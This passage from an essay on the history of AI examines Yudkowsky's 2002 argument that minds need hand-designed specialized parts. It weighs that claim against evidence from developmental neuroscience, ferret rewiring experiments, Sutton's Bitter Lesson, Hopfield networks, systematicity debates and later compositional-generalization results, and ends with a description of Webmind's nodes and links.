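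This was a fair description of the networks of the time, but Yudkowsky added the condition that, for training to work, the problem must have a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". Roughly, small changes to the network have to bring small improvements that lead towards a solution. If several changes are useless until all of them are in place, gradual search may never find the combination. Under this condition, the range of problems a network can learn depends on the available computing power and can grow with it.

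The distinction between genericity and generality also does not rule out a generic method producing a general system. That depends on whether any one problem is so broad that a network must acquire many abilities to do well at it. Predicting the next word in a large, varied collection of text turned out to be close to such a problem. A network that has to continue a legal judgment, a chemistry textbook and a computer program will make fewer errors if it learns some law, some chemistry and some programming. Companies train these language models a good deal more before releasing them, but the result is one network that can do all three and combine them. Genericity and generality are still different, but Yudkowsky was wrong to treat the first as a poor route to the second.

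### Where the argument came from

For the evolutionary premise, Yudkowsky relied on Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, attacked what they called the Standard Social Science Model. In a later summary, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) say its most consequential assumption is that the mind consists mostly of general-purpose learning and reasoning mechanisms, with no circuits that natural selection designed for particular kinds of input. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers had absorbed this blank-slate view from the social sciences and that it explained their preference for all-purpose methods.

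Vision was the strongest case for built-in specialization. The light that reaches the eye from a red apple changes greatly between noon and dusk, yet people see the apple as the same color. Infinitely many arrangements of objects and lighting could produce the same flat image, so a visual system can recover the scene only by assuming certain regularities in the world. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that such assumptions are innate, not only in vision but also in language and much of reasoning. They cited experiments in which infants of about ten weeks showed surprise when trick displays made objects seem not to be solid or continuous. They expected psychologists to find many separate mechanisms, not a few unifying principles like the equations that unify electricity and magnetism.

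The argument from vision shows that a learner needs some assumptions, but not how specific they must be or whether the learner could acquire most of them from earlier experience.

The premise is also hard to carry over to AI because Tooby and Cosmides were describing what evolution produces, which they contrasted with engineering. Human engineers can start from scratch, while an evolving species resembles a ship that has to be rebuilt plank by plank at sea. So a messy brain is weak evidence that an artificial mind must be messy. Yudkowsky knew this, but he warned that designers who tidy up the brain's design may leave out something essential, as he thought early AI researchers had done when they ignored mental imagery. He admitted that "we tried it and it didn't work" is too broad an argument, since AIs that could not walk on two legs had also failed. For the claim about imagery, he relied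 on the theory of concepts in Part II of the paper.

A different passage in the same chapter counts against hand design. Tooby and Cosmides reasoned that evolution can arrive at designs that only a superhuman engineer could have planned, because random mutation can hit on solutions that no engineer would have thought of. Selection is a simple, general process, so if it produced the human mind, then a simple process can produce a complex mind. The remaining question is how much time and computation that takes. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so in 2002 it was reasonable to think that programmers would be quicker. But that was a judgment about time and computation, and it did not follow from the mind's complexity.

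### The case against innate knowledge

Many psychologists and neuroscientists at the time rejected the nativist view, including some who worked with neural networks. In *Rethinking Innateness*, Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996) argued that people had confused specialized outcomes with specialized causes. Even if an adult has abilities specific to language or faces, the genes need not contain a plan for each. They thought most specialized outcomes in higher cognition probably come about by general means.

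They were not defending the blank slate, which they considered doomed. They distinguished three ways in which something can be innate:

- Representations: the genes fix the fine pattern of connections in the cortex, and so the knowledge itself.
- Architecture: the genes fix the types of cell, the layers, and how the regions of the brain connect to one another.
- Timing: the genes fix when different parts of the brain grow and start to receive input.

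Elman and colleagues accepted the constraints on architecture and timing but rejected innate representations as rarely if ever tenable. In their view, an infant could be strongly disposed to acquire some piece of knowledge without being born with it. Replying to critics of the book in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?*, Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998) argued that the real disagreement was about how rich and how specialized the innate part is.

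One of their reasons was the gap between the number of connections in the brain and the number of genes. In *Innateness and Emergentism* (1998), Bates, Elman and colleagues compared about 10¹⁴ connections in the human brain with a genome of about 10⁶ genes, of which at most 30% help to build the nervous system. That leaves more than 300 million connections for each of those genes. Geneticists now count only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes the gap wider. The figures rule out a complete genetic wiring diagram, but they are compatible with a moderate nativism, because genes could still encode a short set of rules for growing useful circuits, much as a short program can draw a very large pattern.

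Another reason came from children with brain injuries. Damage to certain areas of the left hemisphere permanently impairs an adult's language, but Bates and colleagues reported that children with similar damage in infancy reached the normal range. Those with injuries to the left temporal region were slower to begin speaking, but the difference was no longer detectable by age seven. The researchers proposed that this region starts out better at extracting fine perceptual detail, which is useful for learning words, and so usually ends up handling language. A small and fairly general bias at birth would then produce an adult brain that appears to have an area made for language.

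### Ferrets with rewired brains

The most famous evidence on this question came from experiments on ferrets in Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. Signals from the eyes and ears normally pass through separate relay stations in the thalamus on their way to the visual and auditory cortex. The researchers removed the usual inputs to the auditory relay in newborn ferrets, and nerve fibers from the retina grew into it instead. The relay was still connected to the auditory cortex, which therefore developed while receiving signals from the eye.

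Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined the rewired auditory cortex. In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a certain angle, and the preferred angles form a regular map, turning around points called pinwheel centers. The rewired cortex developed cells tuned as sharply as those in normal visual cortex, but its map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheel centers per square millimeter in four rewired animals against 4.5 in three normal ones. The pattern of its long-range connections was between those of normal auditory and visual cortex.

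A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could see with this cortex. Pressing on a closed eyelid makes people see flashes of light, which suggests that each sensory area produces its own kind of sensation, whatever sets it off. According to the Pallas Lab, Sarah Pallas began the work in Sur's laboratory and Laurie von Melchner completed it. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the animals to go left for a light detected by the normal side and right for a sound. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. A ferret that experienced it as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left.

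To find which part of the brain was responsible, the researchers first destroyed the visual relay in the thalamus, and the animals still detected the light. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals mostly failed to detect the light but still responded to sounds. With the rewired pathway, the animals could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though with less acuity than normal vision.

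Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the auditory cortex contributed to seeing, but deny that it had taken on a new function. The task required the animals only to detect a light and tell it from a sound, so it did not show that they used the map of edge angles. Perhaps the auditory cortex was applying an operation it already had to an unfamiliar input. The original researchers had similarly suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform certain stereotyped operations, whatever the sense. Makin and Krakauer go further and deny that the cortex can ever take on just any function, even early in life.

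Their objection is a good one against the claim that cortex can learn anything. It gives weaker support to the view that each sensory area needs its own genetic design, because areas that share a stock operation are less specialized than that view requires. Later work at the Pallas Lab also found that rewiring made the cortex worse at processing sound. The experiment concerns only the sensory cortex, so the parts that do Yudkowsky's internal jobs, such as the hippocampus, which helps to store memories, could still need separate designs.

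### The universal learning hypothesis

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2015) used the ferret studies to argue against Yudkowsky's picture of the mind. The forum had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing, and Cannell noted that its founding essays drew on Tooby and Cosmides. He set out the opposite view, the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that a brain learns all its significant mental algorithms. On this view, only the system for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits are innate.

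Cannell defined a universal learning machine as having an initial preference among possible models, a measure of success, and an algorithm that improves the model with experience. Besides the ferrets, he cited devices that let blind people learn a primitive form of vision through the tongue, and blind people who navigate by echoes, which they process largely in the visual cortex. He also cited deep learning, in which simple learning algorithms on fast hardware had recently come to dominate the main tests of image and speech recognition. He thought this was perhaps the only viable path to general AI.

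The first critical commenter replied that the same specialized brain areas appear in the same places in different people, and even in different species. Damage to one area can cause a very specific loss, such as an inability to recognize faces. Some animals can behave in complicated ways as soon as they are born. The commenter also pointed out that the deep learning systems of 2015 needed millions of examples, or days of continuous play, to learn what people learn from far less, which suggests that people start with much stronger assumptions.

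Cannell answered that damage to hardware destroys whatever software it had learned to run, so losing a specific ability does not show that the ability was innate. This seems right. The regular position of the areas is also a weaker objection than it looks, because inputs arrive at much the same places in different people. But he called the rewiring and blindness studies decisive against innate specialized circuitry in the cortex, which is too strong if Makin and Krakauer's alternative is even plausible. He also had no good answer to the point about the number of examples. That point still counts against his theory of the brain, since language models read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, but it counts less against his forecast about AI, because a company can give a machine far more examples than a child gets.

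Cannell divided the brain into six main subsystems, including a memory store, a reward system, and the basal ganglia, which he compared to a central processor that decides how information moves between areas of the cortex. A defender of Yudkowsky could call that a supersystem. Cannell and Yudkowsky differ over how much of the detail must be present before learning starts.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, used the history of AI rather than neuroscience to argue against hand-built complexity. He argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The cost of computation has kept falling exponentially, and search and learning are the two methods that seem to benefit from more computation without limit.

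He gave four examples. The chess programs that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the addition of learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat those models with even less human knowledge. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to search for edges and other chosen features, then replaced them with networks that learn their own features.

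Sutton agreed with Yudkowsky about the complexity of minds. He called their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. But he drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that because the complexity is endless, researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture it.

The 2002 paper does not separate the claim that a mature mind is complex, with many mechanisms for different purposes, from the claim that its designers have to supply that complexity. Yudkowsky argued for the first at length, drawing on the brain and evolution, but offered little argument for the second beyond his doubts about standalone methods. The charge of physics envy applies only to someone who expects the finished mind to be simple, and Sutton did not expect that.

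*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay with hand-picked cases, and in most of them success was easy to measure, as a won game or a correct transcription. The winning methods also used human ideas. As Sutton acknowledged, vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image and so builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. He also conceded that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. The short term mattered on Yudkowsky's schedule, because he had once hoped to finish by 2010 at the latest, and his error was partly that he underestimated how long the job would take.

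### Specialized parts that nobody wrote

Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model uses two paths for addition, and that it identifies Texas as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Nobody programmed these mechanisms; training produced them because they reduced the model's errors. The findings make it harder to maintain that training produces good performance without anything like the organized parts of a mind, which was possible to suspect before researchers could look inside large networks.

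These findings support Yudkowsky's first claim. A capable network does contain different mechanisms for different jobs, and a person who knew only the training rule could not have predicted them. The findings also count against his second claim, because the programmers did not supply the mechanisms. They cover only a few cases, so nobody knows how far the division of labor extends, but they show that one learning rule can produce specialized parts that work together.

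Current language models fit the scheme of Elman and colleagues well. Designers choose the architecture, and they control the timing by deciding what the model learns from at each stage and how large the corrections should be. They leave the representations to training. Elman and colleagues described roughly the same balance between genes and experience in the human brain, though a similar balance in a machine does not show that they were right about people.

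Much of the complexity in language models comes from the human-written text they learn from, which already contains arguments, explanations, plans and computer programs, so the learning rule cannot be credited with all of it. Self-play in Go is a clearer example of a learner finding its own methods, but in a small world with fixed rules. The success of language models shows that programmers need not write the parts of a mind by hand. There is much less evidence on whether the same training could have produced those parts without a record of human thought.

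The first premise of the 2002 argument has held up in a modified form. Competent systems do have many specialized parts, though fewer of them may be innate in people than Tooby and Cosmides believed. The premise about evolution is sound as biology but has little bearing on what engineers can build. The evidence counts most against the unstated premise that the parts will be missing unless somebody designs them. Goertzel's team added specialized modules to Webmind because of its experience with the software rather than because of evolutionary theory.

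Yudkowsky has since shifted his emphasis. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), from the online supplement to his book with Soares, argues that intelligence has underlying regularities that science could discover. Its main example is that brains which evolved to chip handaxes later invented nuclear reactors, with no special brain area for reactors. It compares understanding intelligence to understanding fire, since flames that differ in every detail share a common chemical process. This view is closer to the physicist's outlook than anything in the 2002 paper, although believing in discoverable principles does not require believing that there is only one.

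The page also denies that ChatGPT shows intelligence has to be messy. A large network may produce one behavior through machinery in a thousand places, but another kind of mind might not. In 2002 Yudkowsky warned against expecting a mind to be simple, and now he and Soares warn against assuming that every mind must be as tangled as a language model. The two warnings are compatible, since a mind could have many parts and still be orderly. But nobody has yet built such an orderly general AI, and the systems that have come closest to generality got their parts from training.

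## Combining concepts and the claimed limits of associative networks

Part I of the 2002 paper argues that a mind needs many specialized parts, and Part II describes them and how they fit together. Part II also leads to a narrower objection to neural networks than the charge of physics envy. Yudkowsky describes the task of combining two familiar concepts into a mental picture of something new. In 2001 he had already claimed that a popular kind of network could not do this.

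### Five levels of organization

Yudkowsky divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

- Code: the program's source code and data structures, which correspond to neurons in a person.
- Sensory modalities: subsystems such as vision, which detect features in layers from simple to complex and can also work in reverse to construct imagery.
- Concepts: reusable patterns, such as "red", that the mind abstracts from experience and keeps in long-term storage.
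- Thoughts: temporary structures of concepts, typically a silent sentence, that build or change a mental image.
- Deliberation: sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design.

In Yudkowsky's design, programmers write the modalities, while the mind learns its concepts and invents its thoughts on the spot. The visual modality makes a tilted chess pawn look like the same pawn at a new angle, but recognizing two different butterflies as butterflies takes a concept. People learn to recognize butterflies using a visual system they are born with.

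He thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level directly and leave out the levels beneath it. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers by following a few rules about bits. A team that knew nothing about bits might try to store every sum as a separate fact, which would take about eighteen billion billion entries. He considered semantic networks even worse off, because if someone renamed all the nodes at random, nobody could work out which had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". He conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair and did not prove that this mistake had caused AI's actual failures.

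### The triangular light bulb

To show how much work the missing levels do, Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. From brief glimpses of his own thinking, and some guesswork, he reconstructed the steps:

1. The mind picks out shape as the relevant aspect of "triangular", and ignores the color or line width of any remembered triangle.
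2. It imposes that shape on "light bulb". It does not impose anything bulb-like on a triangle.
3. A conflict appears, because a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid.
4. "Pyramid" takes the place of "triangle". Yudkowsky guessed that the mind tries several related concepts at once and keeps the best fit.
5. The pyramid is made of glass, which it inherits from "light bulb", and glass with sharp edges cuts people. This is a second conflict.
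6. The edges become rounded, and the image settles.

He estimated that all this took under a second. Since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, the brain has time for fewer than 200 steps in sequence, though it can do many things in parallel at each step.

He called the proposed process "holonic conflict resolution", using Arthur Koestler's word for something that is both a whole and a part of a larger whole. A concept acts first on the high-level features of an image, such as the overall shape of an object. These control lower-level features such as surfaces, which control edges and smaller details. At each level the system checks for conflicts and either resolves them there or passes them back up. It can therefore replace the triangle with a pyramid before it has drawn any edges. It stops when the picture is good enough and does not search for the best possible one.

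Yudkowsky presented the light bulb as an illustration, not as evidence. To support the claim that people think in images at all, he cited research on mental imagery, including experiments in which imagined pictures left faint visual afterimages. That research supports a role for the visual system but does not establish his sequence of steps. He also described the process as a framework that still needed actual methods for finding and resolving conflicts. He was therefore comparing existing neural networks with a program that nobody had written.

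### How the design would learn concepts

In the 2002 paper, as in his 2001 milestones, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to replace hand-written concepts with its own, because he expected a butterfly concept written by a programmer to be less rich than one abstracted from many experiences of butterflies.

A learned concept has to recognize its instances, which Yudkowsky calls satisfaction, and change a mental image to fit the concept, which he calls imposition. He thought an ordinary neural network could easily learn to recognize red. Imposing red is harder, because a red lemon must keep its outline, curvature and pitted skin. A network trained to make images look as red as possible to a red-detector might produce a flat, bright red patch in the shape of a lemon. Yudkowsky allowed that a general network could conceivably learn to make smaller changes, but he strongly doubted that people form concepts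 this way.

Yudkowsky's simplest alternative was a stored pattern that could be used both to recognize a concept and to imagine it. Suppose an AI is playing a game in which only certain objects open a lock, and color is a single number from 0 to 100 (Yudkowsky used three dimensions). The objects that worked had the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, while the others were spread over the whole scale. The AI detects the cluster and records its mean, 10, and its standard deviation, about 1.4. An object at 11 fits the concept, but one at 60 does not. To imagine another object in this color, the AI loads the value 10 into the part of its visual system that controls color.

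This works only for concepts close to what the senses already measure. For "five", Yudkowsky proposed that the AI remember one group of five things and try to pair its members one to one with those of a new group, with nothing left over. If it relaxes the rule about leftovers, it gets "more than five" or "at most five" from the same procedure. A built-in counter would be faster, but the AI could not take it apart and reuse the pieces. The AI might also lack the related concepts it would have picked up by learning to count. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that has "triangle" but not "pyramid" probably cannot picture the light bulb.

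He planned to teach such concepts through small tasks in a simulated world. For "five", the AI might face a row of gates, each of which opens only if it picks the option with five billiard balls. With two options at each gate, it would pass ten in a row by luck only once in 1,024 attempts. Like anyone who trains neural networks, the programmers would also have to rule out shortcuts, such as a concept of "things that take about 20 milliseconds to process".

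### A Hopfield network with four units

In 2001, Yudkowsky singled out the Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory. John Hopfield described it in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) and showed that it could recover a whole memory from any sufficiently large part.

The mathematics is short, and Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, set it out in full. Each of the *N* units has the value +1 or −1 and connects to all the others. To store one pattern, in which unit *i* has the value ξ*ᵢ*, the programmer sets the weight between units *i* and *j* to

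*Jᵢⱼ* = ξ*ᵢ*ξ*ⱼ* / *N*

Two units that have the same value in the pattern get a positive weight, and two that differ get a negative one. This is a form of Hebbian learning. To store several patterns, the programmer adds up their products before dividing by *N*. The network then updates one randomly chosen unit at a time: the unit adds up the values of the others, each multiplied by its weight, and takes the sign of the total. The energy of the whole state is

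*E* = −½ Σ *Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*

where *x* stands for the current values and the sum runs over all *i* and *j* that differ. It counts each pair twice, hence the half. An update can lower the energy or leave it alone, but never raise it, so the network runs downhill until it settles.

Take four units and store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The weight is 0.25 between the first two units and between the last two, and −0.25 for the other four pairs. In the stored pattern each of the six pairs contributes −0.25, so the energy is −1.5. Now flip the second unit, which gives (+1, −1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include this unit now contribute +0.25 each, so the energy rises to 0. The input to the second unit is

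(0.25 × 1) + (−0.25 × −1) + (−0.25 × −1) = 0.75

This is positive, so the unit returns to +1. The inputs to the other three units are 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which have the same signs as their current values, so none of them changes. The energy falls back to −1.5, and the network has recovered the memory.

The stored pattern could represent an ordinary light bulb. The second unit represents its shape, with +1 for round and −1 for triangular, and the other three represent other features, such as its material. The state with one flipped unit then represents a triangular light bulb, and the network turns it back into a round one. The process that repairs a damaged memory therefore also reverses a deliberate change made to imagine something new.

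A programmer could prevent this by holding the shape unit at −1. The other units would keep their values, so the network would represent something triangular with the other features of a bulb. But the programmer would have chosen shape as the relevant feature, and the network would not have turned a flat triangle into a pyramid or detected the sharp edges.

Storing more patterns does not solve the problem either. A Hopfield network can settle into states that nobody stored, and Yampolskaya and Mehta explain that most commonly these are mixtures of an odd number of stored patterns. In a simple mixture of three, each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. The mixture is a new pattern, but it does not depend on the order of the stored patterns, whereas "triangular" has to modify "light bulb" and not the reverse.

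The four-unit example shows that settling into a stored pattern is a different operation from imposing one concept on another, so something else has to do the imposing. It doesn't rule out every Hopfield network that might represent the light bulb, since a better way of encoding shapes and objects might help.

### The argument of April 2001

The mailing-list debate began on 12 April 2001, when Fehlinger (2001), in *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, tried to place *Coding a Transhuman AI* among current theories of the mind. He relied heavily on the neurobiologist Gerald Edelman, who held that symbols and rules are products of thought rather than its components. Edelman and Giulio Tononi had also argued that a signal from outside mostly triggers activity that earlier experience has already organized. For example, a Chinese character means much more to someone who reads Chinese than to someone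 who doesn't, although their eyes receive the same information.

Fehlinger found passages in Yudkowsky's writing on both sides of this divide. Yudkowsky dismissed symbolic programs as brittle, but he also wrote that when someone proposed solving a problem with a neural net, he suspected they did not really understand the problem. Fehlinger thought Yudkowsky could not give up programming, even though he had seen what was wrong with symbolic AI, because a self-improving AI needs source code it can read. Fehlinger asked what would happen to the plan if there was no "neural source code".

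Asked whether his design was symbolic or connectionist, Yudkowsky answered with "a resounding 'No'". He said symbolic programs could represent, after a fashion, how concepts fit together, but that this was the least interesting part and the programs had no real concepts to fit together. In his example of a green hot dog, "hotdog" produces an image in the visual system, and then "green" modifies it. He thought most of the representational power lay in the resulting picture.

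Broderick, the writer who had welcomed the first draft in 1998, thought Fehlinger had identified a central problem. He recalled that in his doctoral dissertation, about twelve years earlier, he had judged Hopfield's models the most plausible account of mental function then available. Yudkowsky asked for specifics, and Broderick linked to lecture notes on how autoassociative networks, which include Hopfield's, complete partial inputs. Yudkowsky answered that he knew these networks well. He thought they were "fine for a monolayer problem" but lacked the structure needed to visualize a triangular light bulb. He also objected that they relaxed one state at a time rather than many superposed states.

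The four-unit example supports him on the main point. An associative memory can complete a pattern at one level of description, but the light bulb requires mutually consistent changes at several levels.

Two days later, Anders Sandberg, who was building network models of memory in Stockholm, pointed out that a larger neural network would not necessarily fail. He agreed that a single Hopfield network was "rather boring", but said the interesting behavior started when researchers connected several of them to each other and to networks of other kinds. He was working on models in which two or more networks learned from one another, and related work on short-term memory had produced ways for networks to represent combinations of features. A network that imagined a triangular light bulb did not seem impossible to him, though he expected the hard part to be binding, or keeping track of which feature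 belongs to which object.

Fehlinger also objected, replying the same day that the choice between symbols and networks was not the point, or at least not the whole of it, and that Yudkowsky's levels were "too static". He quoted the science writer John McCrone, who wrote that in the brain a single neuron or area reaches a meaningful state only once activity across the whole brain has had time to settle. Yudkowsky answered that four layers of different behavior, not counting the code, were hardly static. Neither offered a test that could have resolved the disagreement. Yudkowsky's feature controllers do let high levels influence low ones, so his design was less rigid than Fehlinger made it sound, but Yudkowsky had described it only in words.

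A month later Yudkowsky himself described people confusing a limit of simple networks with a limit of all networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on networks in which the inputs connect directly to the output. Such a network cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, but a network with one middle layer can. In the simpler network, an output unit with weights *a* and *b* and bias *c* turns on when the weights of the active inputs plus the bias total more than zero. To compute exclusive or, it must turn on for either input alone, so *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* are both positive. It must stay off when neither input is on, so *c* is zero or less. Adding the first two conditions gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0, so *a* + *b* + *c* is greater than −*c*, which is at least zero. The unit therefore also turns on when both inputs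 are on, when it should stay off.

Yudkowsky called the resulting "eulogy" for neural networks "incredibly premature". Sandberg corrected him on the history, noting that Minsky and Papert knew an extra layer would solve the problem but doubted that anyone would find a way to train it. Backpropagation later provided one. Like the result in *Perceptrons*, Yudkowsky's remark about monolayer problems was sound, but applying it to networks with many layers would repeat the same mistake.

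Yudkowsky did not always make that mistake himself. In January 2001 he had praised the few AI researchers who built biologically realistic networks, and reserved his scorn for those who called themselves connectionists. In the 2002 paper, he lists completing partial patterns among the things neural tissue does naturally. He also says that even artificial networks are easier to train than ordinary code, because a small change usually breaks a program but makes a network only slightly worse. His case against a deep, trained network as the core of a mind has to rest on his other arguments, about readability and specialized parts, and on his doubt that such a network could learn to impose a concept.

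Associative memory was later used in much larger networks. In the modern Hopfield networks that Yampolskaya and Mehta describe, each update compares the current state with all the stored patterns and produces an average of them weighted strongly toward the closest ones. The number of patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the number of units, whereas in Hopfield's original it grew only in proportion. The update closely resembles attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. A transformer computes its patterns afresh from each input and alternates attention with other processing over many layers. This is close to Sandberg's earlier suggestion of using an associative step as one component of a more complex network.

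### Systematic thought

Philosophers had been arguing about a related problem since the 1980s. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn began by observing that human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Symbolic theories explain this easily, because in them both thoughts are built from the same parts and the mind applies the same rules to any structure of that form.

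Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network has no such explanation. It might have one unit for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", but then it could have the first without the second. It might instead have separate units for John, the girl and loving, but all three would be active for both thoughts, so the network would represent them identically. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that if its builders added machinery to represent structure properly, the network would just be a way of running a symbolic system, as a brain might be. Connectionism would then describe the hardware and add nothing new about thinking.

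Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who worked on neural networks, replied that a network can represent structure without storing symbols. His method, which he set out fully in 1990, gives each thing and each role a list of numbers. Let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and that of loved one (0, 1). To bind a thing to a role, multiply each number in the first list by each number in the second, which gives a small grid, and then add up the grids for all the pairs. In the results below, each row belongs to a person and each column to a role:

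| | John loves the girl | The girl loves John |
|---|---|---|
| John | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| The girl | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without roles, the sum of John and the girl is (1, 1) in both cases. With roles, the two thoughts differ, and the network can identify the lover from the first column. In a realistic network the lists are longer and no single unit stands for John, so the information is spread over the whole pattern of activity.

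Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that this shows only that a network can be systematic, while a theory of the mind has to explain why people always are. They also denied that John is part of Smolensky's pattern the way a word is part of a sentence, since the pattern can exist without any separate activity for John. This is a serious objection to an explanation of human psychology, but it matters less to someone building an AI, who only needs training to produce systematic behavior reliably.

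Yudkowsky's complaint only partly overlaps with Fodor and Pylyshyn's. He agreed that thoughts have structure and that one concept modifies another in a definite direction. But he rejected the symbolic theory they defended, because a rule that joins the tokens "triangular" and "light bulb" does not produce a pyramid or round off its edges. Smolensky's grid does not either. It solves the binding problem that Sandberg mentioned, but does not show how a bound concept changes its target.

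### Tests on later networks

Researchers eventually found ways to measure systematicity. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. The networks got 99.8% right when the test commands were a random sample of all the commands. Lake and Baroni then trained them on "jump" by itself and on other verbs in every combination. When tested on combinations with "jump", the networks got at most 1.2% right. This seemed to strongly support Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

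Later work showed that much of the failure came from how people trained the networks. The COGS test measures how well a model works out the meaning of sentences that combine familiar words in new ways. Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2021) raised a transformer's accuracy on it from 35% to 81% by changing basic choices such as how the model represents positions and when training stops. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, so that each time it had to infer new word meanings from a few examples and combine them. On a similar puzzle, 25 people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time. The network did so about 82% of the time and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. It also solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly, but failed completely when a command required a longer series of actions than any in its training.

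*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) notes in its summary of Lake and Baroni's 2023 result that their network had been optimized specifically for compositional skill. This matters because a child does not need a special curriculum of invented languages. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had doubted that networks could be systematic without in effect becoming symbolic machines, and Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer with no symbolic parts.

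Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug (2025) then found that special training was not always necessary. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, they trained standard networks on families of tasks built from shared parts. Given enough data, large enough networks handled new combinations of those parts, provided that the training tasks covered the possible combinations well. When a network succeeded, the researchers could recover the task's parts from its internal activity with a simple linear formula. This is roughly what Smolensky's theory would predict, although nobody had built his grid into the network.

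A model can give correct answers without using a compositional method. Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka (2025) looked for the part of a transformer most responsible for its success on new combinations of words, and found that this part used grammatical features but also relied on a non-compositional procedure. The homomorphism paper addresses this problem with a measure of how well a model's internal representations preserve the structure of what they represent, regardless of its task score.

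Image generators provide a more direct test of the light bulb, because they have to turn the words into a picture. *GenEval*, which Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt introduced in 2023, includes prompts that give two objects different colors, such as a purple wine glass and a black apple. A separate program checks whether each object has the right color. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, succeeded on 6% of these prompts, and its larger successor SDXL on 23%. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen-Image team reported 77%, and 83% after further training with rewards. These figures need some caution, because Amita Kamath and colleagues found later that year that GenEval's overall scores for newer models could differ from human judgments by as much as 17.7 percentage points, though an error of that size could not explain a rise from 6% to 83%.

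Image generators have had more difficulty with shape than with color. In *T2I-CompBench++* (2025), Kaiyi Huang and colleagues used a model to answer questions about each generated image and scored the result from 0 to 1. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.81 for giving objects the right colors and 0.59 for the right shapes, while DALL-E 3 scored 0.78 and 0.62. Yudkowsky had said in 2002 that a triangular light bulb was a trickier combination than a green one, and he was right about the order of difficulty for these models.

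The way these models learn also solves his puzzle about the red lemon. He had considered training a network to satisfy a red-detector, which would reward it for painting everything red. An image generator of this kind instead learns to remove random noise that has been added to real pictures, using their captions as a guide. A flat red patch scores badly because real red objects have edges, shadows and texture. The network therefore learns to add "red" together with everything that usually accompanies it, and nobody has to specify what a minimal change would be.

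Such a generator starts from noise and tends to set the broad layout of a picture before the fine detail, which loosely resembles Yudkowsky's flow from high-level features to low-level ones. Nobody has identified a separate stage in it that detects a conflict and swaps in a neighboring concept, though training may have produced one. The scores for shape do not test for that stage, because a flat triangle of glass with a filament inside would pass as triangular while avoiding the conflict between flat and solid that Yudkowsky's example was meant to expose.

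## Spreading activation in Webmind

Goertzel gave Webmind's nodes and links roughly the dynamics of an attractor neural network, the family that includes Hopfield networks, although he did not think a Hopfield network could be a mind either. He considered attractor networks a very inefficient way to store memories and wanted them mainly for spreading activation, in which a program passes a numerical quantity along a network's links so that related items become active together.

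### Nodes, links and wanderers

A node in Webmind was a software object that might stand for a word, a document, a concept, a table of prices or a procedure, whereas a unit in a Hopfield network holds a single value. Goertzel likened a node to a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons. It had a threshold rule, as artificial neurons do, but it also contained data and instructions that depended on its type. The engine had about 100 node types. The programmers based the instructions on their own theories of the mind because they did not want to wait for every node to learn everything from scratch.

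The links were even less like those of a neural network. Each had one of about a dozen types, so a programmer could tell whether it meant that one thing resembled another, was a kind of it, or caused it. Links typically had a truth value, which expressed the strength of the relationship and the system's confidence in it. Small mobile programs called wanderers compared the existing links of pairs of nodes and added new links where they detected a relationship.

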